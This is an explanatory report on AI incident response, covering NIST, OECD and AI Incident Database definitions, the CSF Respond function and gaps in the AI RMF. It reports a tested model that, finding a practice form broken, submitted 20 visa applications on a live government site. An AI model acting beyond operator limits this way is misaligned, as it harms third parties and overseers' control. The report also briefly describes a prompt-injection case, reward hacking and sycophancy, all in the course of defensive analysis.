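# Incident response in AI risk management: the Respond function, incident databases and the sharing of failure data

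## What counts as an AI incident?

AI incident response means preparing for AI failures and misuses that get past prevention, limiting the damage, and learning from them. Most of its methods come from cybersecurity, a field that has long planned for successful break-ins. But AI systems also cause harm without a break-in, and the people who work on such cases still disagree about which events count as incidents.

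Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that is hard to classify under most definitions of an AI incident. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's public website instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

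### Events, vulnerabilities, hazards and near misses

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the broadest term, *event*, as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An *adverse event* is an event with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, such as a power failure.

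A single example shows how the other terms differ. Suppose a company lets its customer-support chatbot change account passwords. Each reset it carries out is an event. If a cleverly worded message can make it reset a stranger's password, the chatbot has a *vulnerability*, a weakness that may go unused for years. Once the company connects the flawed chatbot to live accounts, there is a *hazard*, a situation that could plausibly lead to harm. If an attacker sends the message and the chatbot begins to hand over an account, but an employee happens to notice and locks it, that is a *near miss*. If nobody notices and the attacker gets the account, it is an *incident*.

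*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under these definitions, a near miss is a type of hazard. Elements of a system's design, training and operating context can also be hazards, so the chatbot's flaw could qualify as one before any attacker appeared.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near misses more narrowly. The database is a public collection of AI failures, compiled from press reports and other open sources. It accepts a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the injury or loss. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard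 prevented the harm. Under the guide, an error becomes an incident when it has consequences. For example, a court citation invented by an AI tool is normally a product error if a lawyer catches it in draft, but it becomes an incident once the lawyer files it.

That rule about safeguards makes sense for a public archive, which would otherwise fill up with reports of safeguards working as intended. It would work poorly inside a company, where the safety team should hear about a safeguard that fires a hundred times a week. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a looser test. Since September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI; this report says AI. The three agencies define a near miss as any occurrence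 that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one, whatever stopped it.

### Three definitions and three cases

Security specialists think in terms of three properties: confidentiality (only the right people can read information), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) and availability (it is there when people need it). Nelson and colleagues use a statutory definition of a *cybersecurity incident*, which is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" one of these properties without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable use policies. The definition does not mention harm to people, and it covers some close calls because it includes the word "imminently".

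The OECD started from harm instead. Perset and Aranda drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. For them an *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
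- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers a wide range of harms. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, a company's financial loss counts as harm to property, and disinformation can count as a violation of rights. Training a model on proprietary material can qualify even before the model is deployed. But the harm must have happened. If it only could have happened, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

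An incident in the AI Incident Database is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm need only be alleged because the editors work from public sources and do not rule on disputed facts. To decide whether the AI's part was important, Atherton and McGregor ask whether this specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. They also exclude ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage that lasts an afternoon is not an incident unless it has some further consequence, even if many people complain. The database classes material about a risk with no associated event separately, as an "issue".

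The three definitions classify the visa applications and two simpler cases as follows. The AI Incident Database gives one of the simpler cases, the wrongful arrest, as an example of an incident.

| Case | NIST: cybersecurity incident | OECD: AI incident | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest an innocent person after a facial recognition match | No: the system's security is intact | Yes: a violation of rights | Yes: harm |
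| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | No | No: a hazard | Yes: near harm |
| A model under test files 20 visa applications on a live government site | Arguable: no compromise, but perhaps a breach of policy | Probably not: at most a hazard | Arguable: depends on what harm was close |

By the State Department's account, its systems kept their confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the visa case could meet NIST's definition only under the clause about policies. The unprocessed forms did not obviously cause any of the OECD's four harms. An editor of the AI Incident Database would need a credible chain of events leading to real harm, plus an outside factor that interrupted it. The department's handling of the forms might be that factor, but someone would first have to specify what harm would otherwise have followed.

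Still, most people would want someone to record the visa forms case. The October guidance from NIST and its partners has a category for it, the *control incident*. This covers significant actions that an AI agent (a system that acts through tools to reach a goal) takes without instruction and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. The action need not affect anyone outside, cause harm or breach security. The visa forms case fits this definition, though one could dispute whether the agent's action was "significant".

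Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that most policy-oriented definitions require realised harm, while broader ones also include harm that did not materialise. The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection, uses a broader definition but requires that the event has become public. Laws tend to define narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, because a legal definition determines who must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, along with choices such as who reports and whether they may stay anonymous. This seems right, because a regulator with a small staff and a researcher looking for early warnings have good reasons to want different definitions, provided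 that nobody adds up their counts as if they measured the same thing.

### Attacks on AI, and harm from AI

At a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk", Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two working categories in *AI Incident Management*. In an *AI cybersecurity incident*, someone attacks the AI, for example by stealing a model, poisoning its training data, or slipping hostile instructions into its input (prompt injection). In an *AI-induced incident*, harm comes from the misuse or malfunction of an AI system whose security has not been compromised. Misuse includes using a model to help make a bioweapon. Malfunction includes hallucinations (confident falsehoods), reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend) and flattery that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm.

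Attacks on AI fit the existing security definition well. Model theft, for example, is a loss of confidentiality. It fits the harm-based definitions less well. The owner's financial loss would count as harm under the OECD definition, but copying a file is not obviously the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system that the definition also requires. Atherton and McGregor would probably exclude a plain theft too, since the AI did nothing to cause it.

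Misuse and malfunction can cause harm without a security breach. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the service is still running, so a team that watches for compromised systems has nothing to find. Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of cybersecurity incidents, all of which involve an attacker, but most AI failures have not involved one. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 AI incidents that took place between 1988 and 2021 and were covered in the media, of which 95% were unintentional. That figure comes from press coverage and predates the spread of deepfake scams, so the share is presumably lower today, but it would have to fall below half before a definition built around attackers covered most AI incidents.

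Even some attacks that use AI fall outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident that NIST shares with CISA. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists three roles that AI can play in an incident: victim, deceiver and force-multiplier. A model that writes an attacker's phishing emails is a deceiver. The attacker's targets may well suffer a cybersecurity incident, but the model itself is working properly, and Nelson places this role outside the definition.

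Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate project for each category, one to update NIST's security guidance for attacks on AI and one to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Within the second project, they prioritized harms to national security and public safety. A wrongful arrest is clearly an AI-induced incident, but it could easily get little attention in that project.

Prompt injection is hard to fit into this split because the AI agent is both the target of an attack and the cause of the damage. For example, a stranger might hide instructions in a web page, and an agent might obey them by emailing out a customer list. For control incidents, NIST and its partners treat such actions as instructed, though by the wrong person, so the injection does not count as a loss of control. They also note that the categories can overlap, since an agent acting without instructions can break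 into a third party's system and cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident there. Atherton and McGregor avoid the problem by treating misuse, failure and security as lenses, more than one of which may apply to the same record.

The split is also hard to apply in practice because it sorts incidents by cause, and the cause is often unknown when the alarm is raised. A chatbot that suddenly gives out private data may be under attack, or may have had a bad update. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points out that it is hard to infer the reason for an AI system's behaviour from the behaviour itself, and that failures are closely tied to the setting in which the system runs. By November the categories had grown slightly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the report of the May workshop, lists "unintended actions" alongside misuse and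 malfunction.

### Who sees what

An AI incident can involve four parties. The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* puts it to use in a product or process. The *user* works with that product. An *affected third party* suffers the consequences but may never use the product. Atherton and McGregor count anyone who intentionally uses a system as a deployer, so their records classify a scammer using a voice-cloning tool as a deployer. This section keeps users separate from deployers because they see different things.

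A developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor inputs and outputs. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers of monitoring: fast automatic filters that screen each exchange, slower ones that re-examine whatever the first filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs. But the developer often cannot see the consequences of an output. In the facial recognition case, the company that built the software cannot tell from a match whether the police discarded it or made an arrest.

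The police force, as deployer, does see the arrest. A deployer generally knows which permissions it gave the system, who approved its output and what happened next. It usually knows much less about how the developer trained the model, and Sidhu and colleagues add that it may be unable to monitor some of what users supply. The user, here the officer at the screen, sees one exchange and cannot tell whether a result is a one-off or part of a pattern. The person arrested may not learn for months that software was involved.

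So no single party has all the signs of harm. Automatic monitoring does not solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also argue that when harm is spread thinly over many people, detection may depend entirely on reports from those affected.

The visa applications were an easy case in this respect, since Anthropic was both developer and deployer and held the records of its own test. The State Department, the third party, received 20 incomplete forms, which presumably looked much like other incomplete forms. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the department probably could not otherwise have traced the forms to a model under test.

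## Why do cybersecurity frameworks include a Respond function?

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) lists outcomes for organisations to aim at when they manage security risks. It has six top-level groups, called functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Respond covers what an organisation does after it detects an incident, and Recover covers restoring whatever the incident affected. An organisation that works through the whole framework therefore has to plan what to do if its defences fail.

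### Why plan for failure?

Organisations can choose their software and train their staff, but they cannot control when or how attackers will attack. Nelson and colleagues (2025) therefore advise them to assume that "another incident is inevitable". Cichonski, Millar and colleagues (2012) had already written in *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* that prevention can reduce the number of incidents, but that some risk always remains after controls are in place.

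Scale alone makes this plausible. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1% chance of having a password stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that nobody's password is stolen is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Attackers can also exploit flaws in software. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in common software at about 20,000 a year. Defenders have to choose which to fix first, and attackers can use the others in the meantime. A small firm won't inevitably have an incident in any one year, but even an unlikely incident is worth planning for if it could ruin the firm.

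A company can add more layers of prevention, following the principle of *defence in depth*, which engineers also use in nuclear power. Under this principle, a system should never rely on a single layer, however strong, to stop a fault from becoming a disaster. Ee and colleagues illustrate it with an accident in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. The fall had disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft had made two more useless, so only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

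Layers give much less protection when one event can defeat several of them. If four layers each fail independently one time in ten, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. But a single accident at Goldsboro disabled three layers. A tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries at once. Ee and colleagues therefore stress that layers should be independent and differ in design.

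A stolen password can defeat several of an office network's defenses at once. The firewall, the encryption and the file permissions may all treat the thief as a legitimate employee, so another barrier of the same kind adds little. Detection and response instead depend on what the thief does after getting in. They also help against methods that nobody foresaw, since a team can lock an account without having predicted how its password would leak. Ee and colleagues similarly expect frameworks built around functions to hold up better against unknown threats than frameworks built around known attack techniques.

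The damage also depends on how much time the intruder has. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an attack may be more obvious in its later stages, but by then its impact and scope may be much larger. A team that waits until it is certain may therefore face a bigger incident. In the SolarWinds attack, Russia-linked hackers used a software provider's update process to infect 18,000 companies. Three years later, according to Ee and colleagues, experts were still not confident that they had uncovered its full extent.

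Organizations with a good response team still need prevention, which Cichonski and colleagues considered often cheaper and more effective than reacting to incidents afterwards. They also warned that weak security can produce more incidents than the team can handle, which leads to slow or incomplete recovery.

### From a four-phase cycle to six functions

NIST's guidance on incident response goes back to 1991. *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Grance, Kent and Kim, 2004), the first edition of Special Publication 800-61, replaced that early document. It explained how to set up and staff a response capability and how to handle various kinds of incident. Nelson describes the original guide's purpose as helping organisations build a new function.

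In the 2012 edition, known as Revision 2, Cichonski and colleagues presented incident response as a cycle of four phases:

1. Preparation: the organisation trains a team, gathers tools and tries to prevent incidents.
2. Detection and analysis: the team notices an incident and works out what it is.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery: the team stops the incident from spreading, removes its causes and restores normal service.
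4. Post-incident activity: the team reports on the cause and cost, and uses the lessons to prepare for the next incident.

The team could also go back a step. For example, while removing malicious software from one computer, it might return to detection to check whether other computers had the same infection.

The CSF originated in February 2013, when President Obama ordered the development of a voluntary framework to protect critical infrastructure, such as systems vital to the economy or public health. NIST published the *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* in 2014, with five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST intended organisations to perform them concurrently, and wanted a common language for executives and technical staff. Response now appeared beside prevention in a document for senior managers, who had little reason to read a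 manual for incident handlers.

The next version, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), was a compatible update. CSF 2.0 (NIST, 2024) made larger changes, addressing organisations of every size and sector and adding a sixth function, Govern. Much of Govern came from Identify, which previously contained the categories on governance, risk strategy and supply chains, as NIST's list of withdrawn elements shows. CSF 2.0 applies to AI systems as well as other technology, but NIST has a separate AI Risk Management Framework for the wider risks of AI.

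In April 2025 Nelson and colleagues rewrote the incident guide around CSF 2.0, as Revision 3, and dropped the separate four-phase cycle. They write that incidents were relatively rare and narrow when the previous edition appeared, and organisations usually dealt with them in a day or two. A separate team could handle each incident and review it afterwards. Now incidents are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. If a team learns something in March but saves it for a review in June, attackers can use the same method for three months. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend that teams often share lessons as soon as they identify them.

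They may have exaggerated how calm things used to be. In 2012, Cichonski and colleagues already warned that attacks often compromised personal and business data and had become more numerous and more damaging. The objection to late lessons still holds, because it depends only on how long recovery takes today.

Revision 3 also has far less practical instruction. The 2012 edition listed what to keep in a "jump kit", a portable case that typically held a laptop with forensic software, blank storage media and cables. Nelson and colleagues concluded that such details now change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover. They instead rated each CSF outcome as a high, medium or low priority for incident response and added recommendations to some. This format is easier to keep current, though a newly formed team might well prefer the older guide. Organisations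 may still use whichever response cycle suits them.

### What happens inside Respond

An incident reaches Respond by way of Detect. Cichonski and colleagues wrote that an organisation may record millions of possible signs of incidents in a day, so software has to discard most of them before a person looks. Analysts study what remains, compare it with criteria that the organisation has set in advance, and declare an incident if it meets them. The declaration puts the response plan into action. CSF 2.0 divides the work that follows into four categories:

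- *Incident management:* staff confirm that the incident is real, judge its severity, set priorities, call in more people or more senior managers, and decide when recovery should begin.
- *Incident analysis:* investigators establish what happened, why it happened and how far it has spread, and they preserve the evidence.
- *Incident response reporting and communication:* the organisation coordinates with everyone who has a part in the response, notifies those it must notify, and shares information that could help others.
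- *Incident mitigation:* responders contain the incident, which means stopping it from expanding. They then eradicate it, for example by deleting malicious software, disabling compromised accounts and fixing the weaknesses that the attacker used.

Nelson and colleagues call prioritizing incidents perhaps the most critical decision in incident response, and they advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. A team might instead consider how important the affected systems are, what data is at risk, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be.

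Analysis and mitigation can conflict. Cutting an attacker off limits the harm, but it also stops responders from watching what the attacker does next. Some organisations redirect the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment, to collect more evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment in this way can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or reach other systems, and they recommend consulting the legal department beforehand. Too little analysis is also risky, because if responders examine only the computers they already know about, the attack may continue on others.

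Recovery can start while the response is still under way. Staff check backups before using them, since a backup may contain the same malicious software as the affected system. They then restore services in a sensible order, confirm that everything works, and declare the recovery over when it meets the plan's criteria.

CSF 2.0 places lessons from incident response in a category called Improvement, which belongs to the Identify function. Respond used to have its own improvements category, but NIST merged it with similar items from Protect and Detect so that one category collects lessons from all six functions. An organisation can use these lessons to change how it trains staff after an incident, or how it responds to incidents after a training exercise.

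### One stolen password, six functions

Suppose a company's accounts clerk types a password and a one-time code into a fake login page, and a thief immediately uses both to log in to the real system.

Managers made some of the most important decisions months earlier, under Govern, when they decided who may lock an account and who may shut down an entire service. Nelson and colleagues recommend putting each person's role in a response in writing and giving them the authority to carry it out. If the engineer on duty had to wake a director before locking one account, the thief could gain an hour.

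Under Identify, the company listed its systems and data, decided which mattered most, and wrote and rehearsed its response plan. The engineer can see from the list that the clerk's account has access to suppliers' bank details.

Under Protect, the company decided how much harm a single account could do. It might have let the clerk enter a change to a supplier's bank details but required a colleague to approve it. It also decided which data to back up and which activity to log, because without logs nobody could reconstruct what the thief had done.

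Detect begins with an alert at two in the morning that someone has logged in as the clerk from an unfamiliar country and is downloading hundreds of invoices. An analyst has to decide whether this is an incident. The clerk could be travelling and catching up on work, so the analyst phones, learns that the clerk is at home, and declares an incident.

Under Respond, the team classifies the case as an account takeover and puts it ahead of an infected spare laptop, because the thief may be able to redirect payments. With money at risk, the team locks the account instead of watching the thief for a while to learn more. It also ends all open sessions, since a new password alone might leave the thief logged in. Investigators then look for the same signs elsewhere and find a second compromised account and a rule in the clerk's mailbox that forwards invoices to an outside address. They lock the second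 account and delete the rule. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers work out whom it must notify, and someone warns the suppliers to distrust any message about new bank details.

In the Recover function, staff mainly decide which records to trust. They compare the current bank details with a copy from before the theft and correct any that the thief changed. They give the two employees new passwords and monitor the restored accounts. When the checks meet the plan's criteria, the person in charge declares the recovery over and completes a report.

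The team must act on some lessons before that report is finished. During the investigation, it sends the address of the fake page to whoever runs the email filter, in case other employees are about to click on the same link. Other changes take longer. The company might adopt a login method that a fake page cannot copy, which would be a change to the Protect function. If the engineer had to wake a director, the company might also rewrite the rule about who can lock accounts.

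The CSF leaves these choices to each organisation. It lists outcomes, such as "Incidents are contained", without prescribing how to achieve them. A bank and a bakery, for example, could reasonably respond differently to a stolen password.

### Does preparation reduce losses?

NIST has long maintained that good preparation and response reduce the harm from incidents, but its guides give no data to support this. The 2014 framework gave planning and exercises as an example of an investment that leads to timely response and less disruption. Nelson and colleagues write that effective response processes minimise data loss and disruption. When NIST (2025) announced their revision, it said the new version would help organisations reduce the number and impact of incidents, but again gave no estimate.

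The argument is strongest for containment itself, since a thief cannot redirect payments through a locked account. It is less clear whether a written plan, a standing team or an annual exercise gets the account locked sooner, or how much money that saves. The plan may be out of date, or the exercise may have rehearsed the wrong attack. People with practical experience wrote the guides, which makes the claim that preparation helps credible, but their experience is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

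Companies that rehearse their response to incidents probably also tend to have better logs, newer software and larger security budgets, and any of these could explain lower losses. Comparing the losses of prepared and unprepared companies therefore would not show whether preparation itself reduces losses.

Averages can also mislead. One company might notice only two incidents in a year, each costing $1 million. A second might suffer the same two but, because it has better monitoring, also catch eight minor ones costing $10,000 each. The second company's average loss per incident would be $208,000, about a fifth of the first company's, even though its total recorded losses would be slightly higher. Figures from firms that sell response services deserve particular caution, because those firms profit from a flattering comparison.

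A fairer test would compare similar companies hit by the same attack, such as recipients of the SolarWinds update, to see whether those that had rehearsed contained it sooner. Companies may already have some of the data, since Cichonski and colleagues advised organisations in 2012 to report the cause and cost of incidents and to measure how effective their response capability was.

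## Does AI risk management need its own Respond function?

NIST's main framework for AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF, 2023), has no Respond function. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and entries on incidents are scattered among all of them. Whether NIST should gather these entries into a fifth function depends on what they leave out and on whether organisations act on them where they are.

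### Where the AI RMF puts response

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers fairness, privacy and other concerns as well as safety and security. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that sets out the functions, divides them into 72 outcomes. Organisations may choose among these, so a company can truthfully say it uses the AI RMF while skipping every outcome on incidents.

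Suppose a bank wants an AI model to decide on loan applications. Under Map, its staff work out what the model is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, and make a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they test the model for errors and bias, and keep monitoring it once it is in use. Under Manage, they decide which risks to deal with first and what to do about them. Govern applies across the other three functions and includes policies, training and responsibilities.

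The word "response" has two meanings here. In one entry under Manage, responding to a risk means mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The bank could respond to the risk of bias in this sense by dropping the model before a single customer had used it. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong. These entries bear on it most directly:

- *Govern 4.3:* the organisation has practices that enable AI testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing.
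- *Govern 6.2:* it has contingency processes for failures or incidents in high-risk data or AI systems that come from third parties.
- *Map 5.1:* it estimates how likely and how large each impact is, using public incident reports among other evidence.
- *Manage 2.3:* it follows procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk.
- *Manage 2.4:* it has the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use, and people know whose job that is.
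- *Manage 4.1:* it carries out plans for monitoring deployed systems, which include user feedback, appeal and override, incident response and recovery.
- *Manage 4.3:* it tells the relevant people about incidents and errors, including affected communities, and documents how it tracks, responds to and recovers from them.

Unlike the other entries, Map 5.1 is about learning from other organisations' incidents before having one's own. Measure also includes two relevant entries. Under one, a system should be able to fail safely, and safety metrics should reflect response times for failures. The other covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes.

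Suppose the bank launches its model, and a data supplier changes how it records freelance income. The model starts to reject self-employed people who would have qualified the month before. If the bank has followed the AI RMF, it has a contingency plan for bad data from the supplier, a channel for complaints, someone who can switch the model off, and a process for telling the applicants. But the AI RMF has no entry on ranking this incident against others, finding its cause, or keeping a copy of the model and data that produced the rejections. The CSF has a separate outcome for each.

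The table matches the four categories of the CSF's Respond function to their nearest equivalents in the AI RMF.

| CSF Respond category | Closest AI RMF entries | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Incident management | Govern 6.2; Manage 2.3, 4.1 and 4.3 | Checking reports, ranking and escalating incidents, deciding when recovery starts |
| Incident analysis | Manage 4.3, for tracking | Finding the root cause, preserving evidence, estimating the scale |
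| Reporting and communication | Govern 4.3; Manage 4.3 | Notifying authorities, except through a general entry on legal requirements |
| Incident mitigation | Manage 2.4 | Removing the cause; partial measures, such as withdrawing one permission |

The match is loose, because a phrase like "incident response" in Manage 4.1 could cover nearly everything in the right-hand column. An experienced response team would read it that way, but a bank's data scientists, who may never have handled an incident, might not. In the CSF, Respond alone has 13 outcomes. Manage has the same number, but its outcomes also cover the decision to launch, the budget for dealing with risks and the monitoring of suppliers.

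The AI RMF matches the Respond function most closely on communication, where it goes further by naming affected communities. It matches least well on analysis, which is unfortunate because AI failures are often harder to diagnose than ordinary software faults.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023, has no response function either. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, which they cannot do for the AI RMF. A certified company must react when it falls short of a requirement and consider how to remove the cause, so the standard addresses root causes more firmly than the AI RMF does. But a company can meet every requirement and still have an incident. The standard's controls include a plan for communicating incidents to users, but it has no counterpart to the CSF's detailed outcomes on triage and containment.

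### What companies left out in 2023

The best early evidence on whether AI developers paid attention to incident response comes from Ee and colleagues, who finished their study in October 2023 and posted it as a preprint in 2024. They looked at three ways of borrowing from cybersecurity: organising the work by function, by stage of development, or by the techniques that attackers use. They recommended starting with functions because the AI RMF already existed and was more detailed than the resources for the other two approaches. They advised developers to build on the AI RMF but did not propose adding a Respond function.

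To show how this would work, Ee and colleagues examined the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made at the White House in July 2023. They left out one of the eight commitments as too general and matched each of the other seven to entries in the AI RMF. The commitments covered most of Map and Measure, because the companies had promised to test models before release, publish the models' capabilities and limitations, and research risks to society.

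The Manage function was "noticeably absent" from the companies' commitments. Ee and colleagues matched only one of its 13 entries, in connection with labelling AI-generated content. The companies had promised to let outsiders report vulnerabilities after release, but not to monitor their models in use or respond to incidents. They also hadn't tied test results to any decision about whether to release a model. Ee and colleagues recommended that future commitments include monitoring and incident response, with standards for an effective regimen.

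The analysis covered only short promises. A company could have had a capable response team in 2023 without mentioning it at the White House, and the companies' practices may have changed in the three years since. Still, the analysis shows that when companies and officials listed what responsible AI development involves, they thought of testing and disclosure, and apparently much less of what to do after a failure.

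The same study gives a second example of a list that is mostly about prevention. Ee and colleagues reproduce the highest-priority activities from a guide to using the AI RMF against catastrophic risks, drafted by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The list cites the entries on unknown risks and on deactivation, but the examples it gives for them are independent audits, red-teaming (having testers attack the system) and scaling up in small steps, which mostly serve to prevent an incident or catch a problem early. It includes nothing from Manage 4, the category that mentions incident response by name.

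### Would a fifth function help?

The main argument for a separate function is visibility. Senior managers often know little of a framework beyond its top level. A director who reads only the CSF's six function names learns that the company needs to be able to respond, but would not learn this from "Govern, Map, Measure, Manage".

A Respond function would also make it easier to assign responsibility. Manage 2.4 already says that responsibilities for deactivating a system should be clear, but the bank also needs someone to investigate, reopen the rejected applications and talk to the regulator. If all these tasks belonged to one function, the bank would be more likely to put one person in charge of them.

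Budgets work in a similar way. A manager could spend all the money for Manage on reducing risks before launch and still accurately report that Manage was funded. A separate budget line for Respond would show that no money had gone to a response team.

Separate functions should also make gaps easier to find. Ee and colleagues reported that Manage was missing from the 2023 commitments, but that finding combined two different problems. Nothing in the commitments tied test results to release decisions, and nothing covered incidents. Someone who read only that Manage was missing could fix the first problem and believe nothing else was missing. Ee and colleagues list the generality of the AI RMF as a limitation because it can make gaps hard for frontier developers to spot.

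The CSF's Govern function is a precedent for promoting existing material in this way. The need for some kind of response is, if anything, stronger for AI than for other software. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof, which extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, is a reason to expect to keep finding and fixing problems after launch, but it has no bearing on how many functions a framework should have.

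One objection to a separate Respond function is that Manage already includes response. Ee and colleagues found the gap using the AI RMF as it stood. NIST could add the missing outcomes, such as preserving evidence, as a new category under Manage and keep the existing four functions.

A separate function could do some harm if it led companies to treat response as a job for specialists who appear after a failure. NIST has been moving away from that idea in cybersecurity, and in the 2025 revision of its incident guide it stressed that all six CSF functions play vital roles in incident response. The bank, for example, can keep a copy of its model for investigators only if someone arranged for that months earlier.

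However, cybersecurity reached this point after two decades of practice. The 2025 guide, as Nelson describes it, treats response as an integral part of strategy, but many organisations that use AI have no incident response to integrate yet. They may be closer to where cybersecurity was in 2004, when the first step was to set up a response team.

Another objection is that there are already too many frameworks. Raunak and Cihon listed seven existing resources for participants in the May 2026 workshop to consider, including NIST's own incident guide, an ISO/IEC document and a Japanese government institute's book on AI incident response. A company whose AI agent has followed an attacker's hidden instructions does not want to spend the first hour deciding whether its security plan or its AI plan applies. This is a good reason for each company to have a single response plan, but a weaker reason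 to leave the AI RMF as it is, because a single plan would still need a source for its AI content.

The most interesting objection is that many AI harms are slow, and emergency procedures seem a poor fit for them. Suppose the supplier never changed its data, but the bank's model fits the local economy a little worse each month. The gap between rejection rates in two neighbourhoods grows by a fifth of a percentage point a month. After two years it is nearly five points, but there has been no distinct incident, and the people affected don't know that they are part of a pattern.

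Part of the objection can be answered, because response begins when someone declares an incident, whenever the harm began. If the bank had decided in advance that a gap of two points for three consecutive months counts as an incident, its staff would have declared one within about a year. Cybersecurity teams face the same difficulty with intruders who stay hidden for months, and they still have response plans.

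But containment is less useful here. Switching the model off might send every application to a few overworked loan officers, who could have biases of their own. The bank also has to find the people it wrongly turned down last year and offer them another decision, because restoring a backup won't undo those rejections. The AI RMF's entries on appeal, override and affected communities suit this case better than anything in the CSF's Respond function. If NIST did create a Respond function for AI, copying the CSF's version would be a mistake.

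The lack of a separate Respond function is probably less of a problem than the missing outcomes. A category under Manage that covered triage, evidence, root causes and partial containment would fill most of the gaps in the table. A fifth function would make response somewhat more visible and perhaps bring it some money, but there is little evidence that response gets overlooked without one, mainly one set of commitments and one priority list, both from 2023.

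### What NIST is doing instead

The US government has so far chosen to add AI to existing guidance on incident response. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in both the public and private sectors. According to Raunak and Cihon, under the plan NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, response frameworks and technical capabilities of incident response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" of equipment that responders take to a site.

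Under the same plan, NIST is also to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. These changes are unrelated to response. According to NIST's website, a revised version is in progress. NIST could use the revision to improve the entries on incidents, but it has not announced that it will.

NIST has extended the AI RMF mainly through profiles, which are supplements for a particular technology or sector. It published one on generative AI in July 2024. While a working group was preparing that profile, Ee and colleagues expected it to cover four topics, including incident disclosure. According to the framework's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST released a concept note in April 2026 for another profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile can add detail on response without changing the four functions,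 but only people who read that profile will see it.

The most detailed work on response is in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025 known as the Cyber AI Profile. It goes through the CSF outcome by outcome and describes what changes when AI is involved in three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The draft covers only cybersecurity, so it would help the bank if someone poisoned the model's training data but not if the model drifted on its own.

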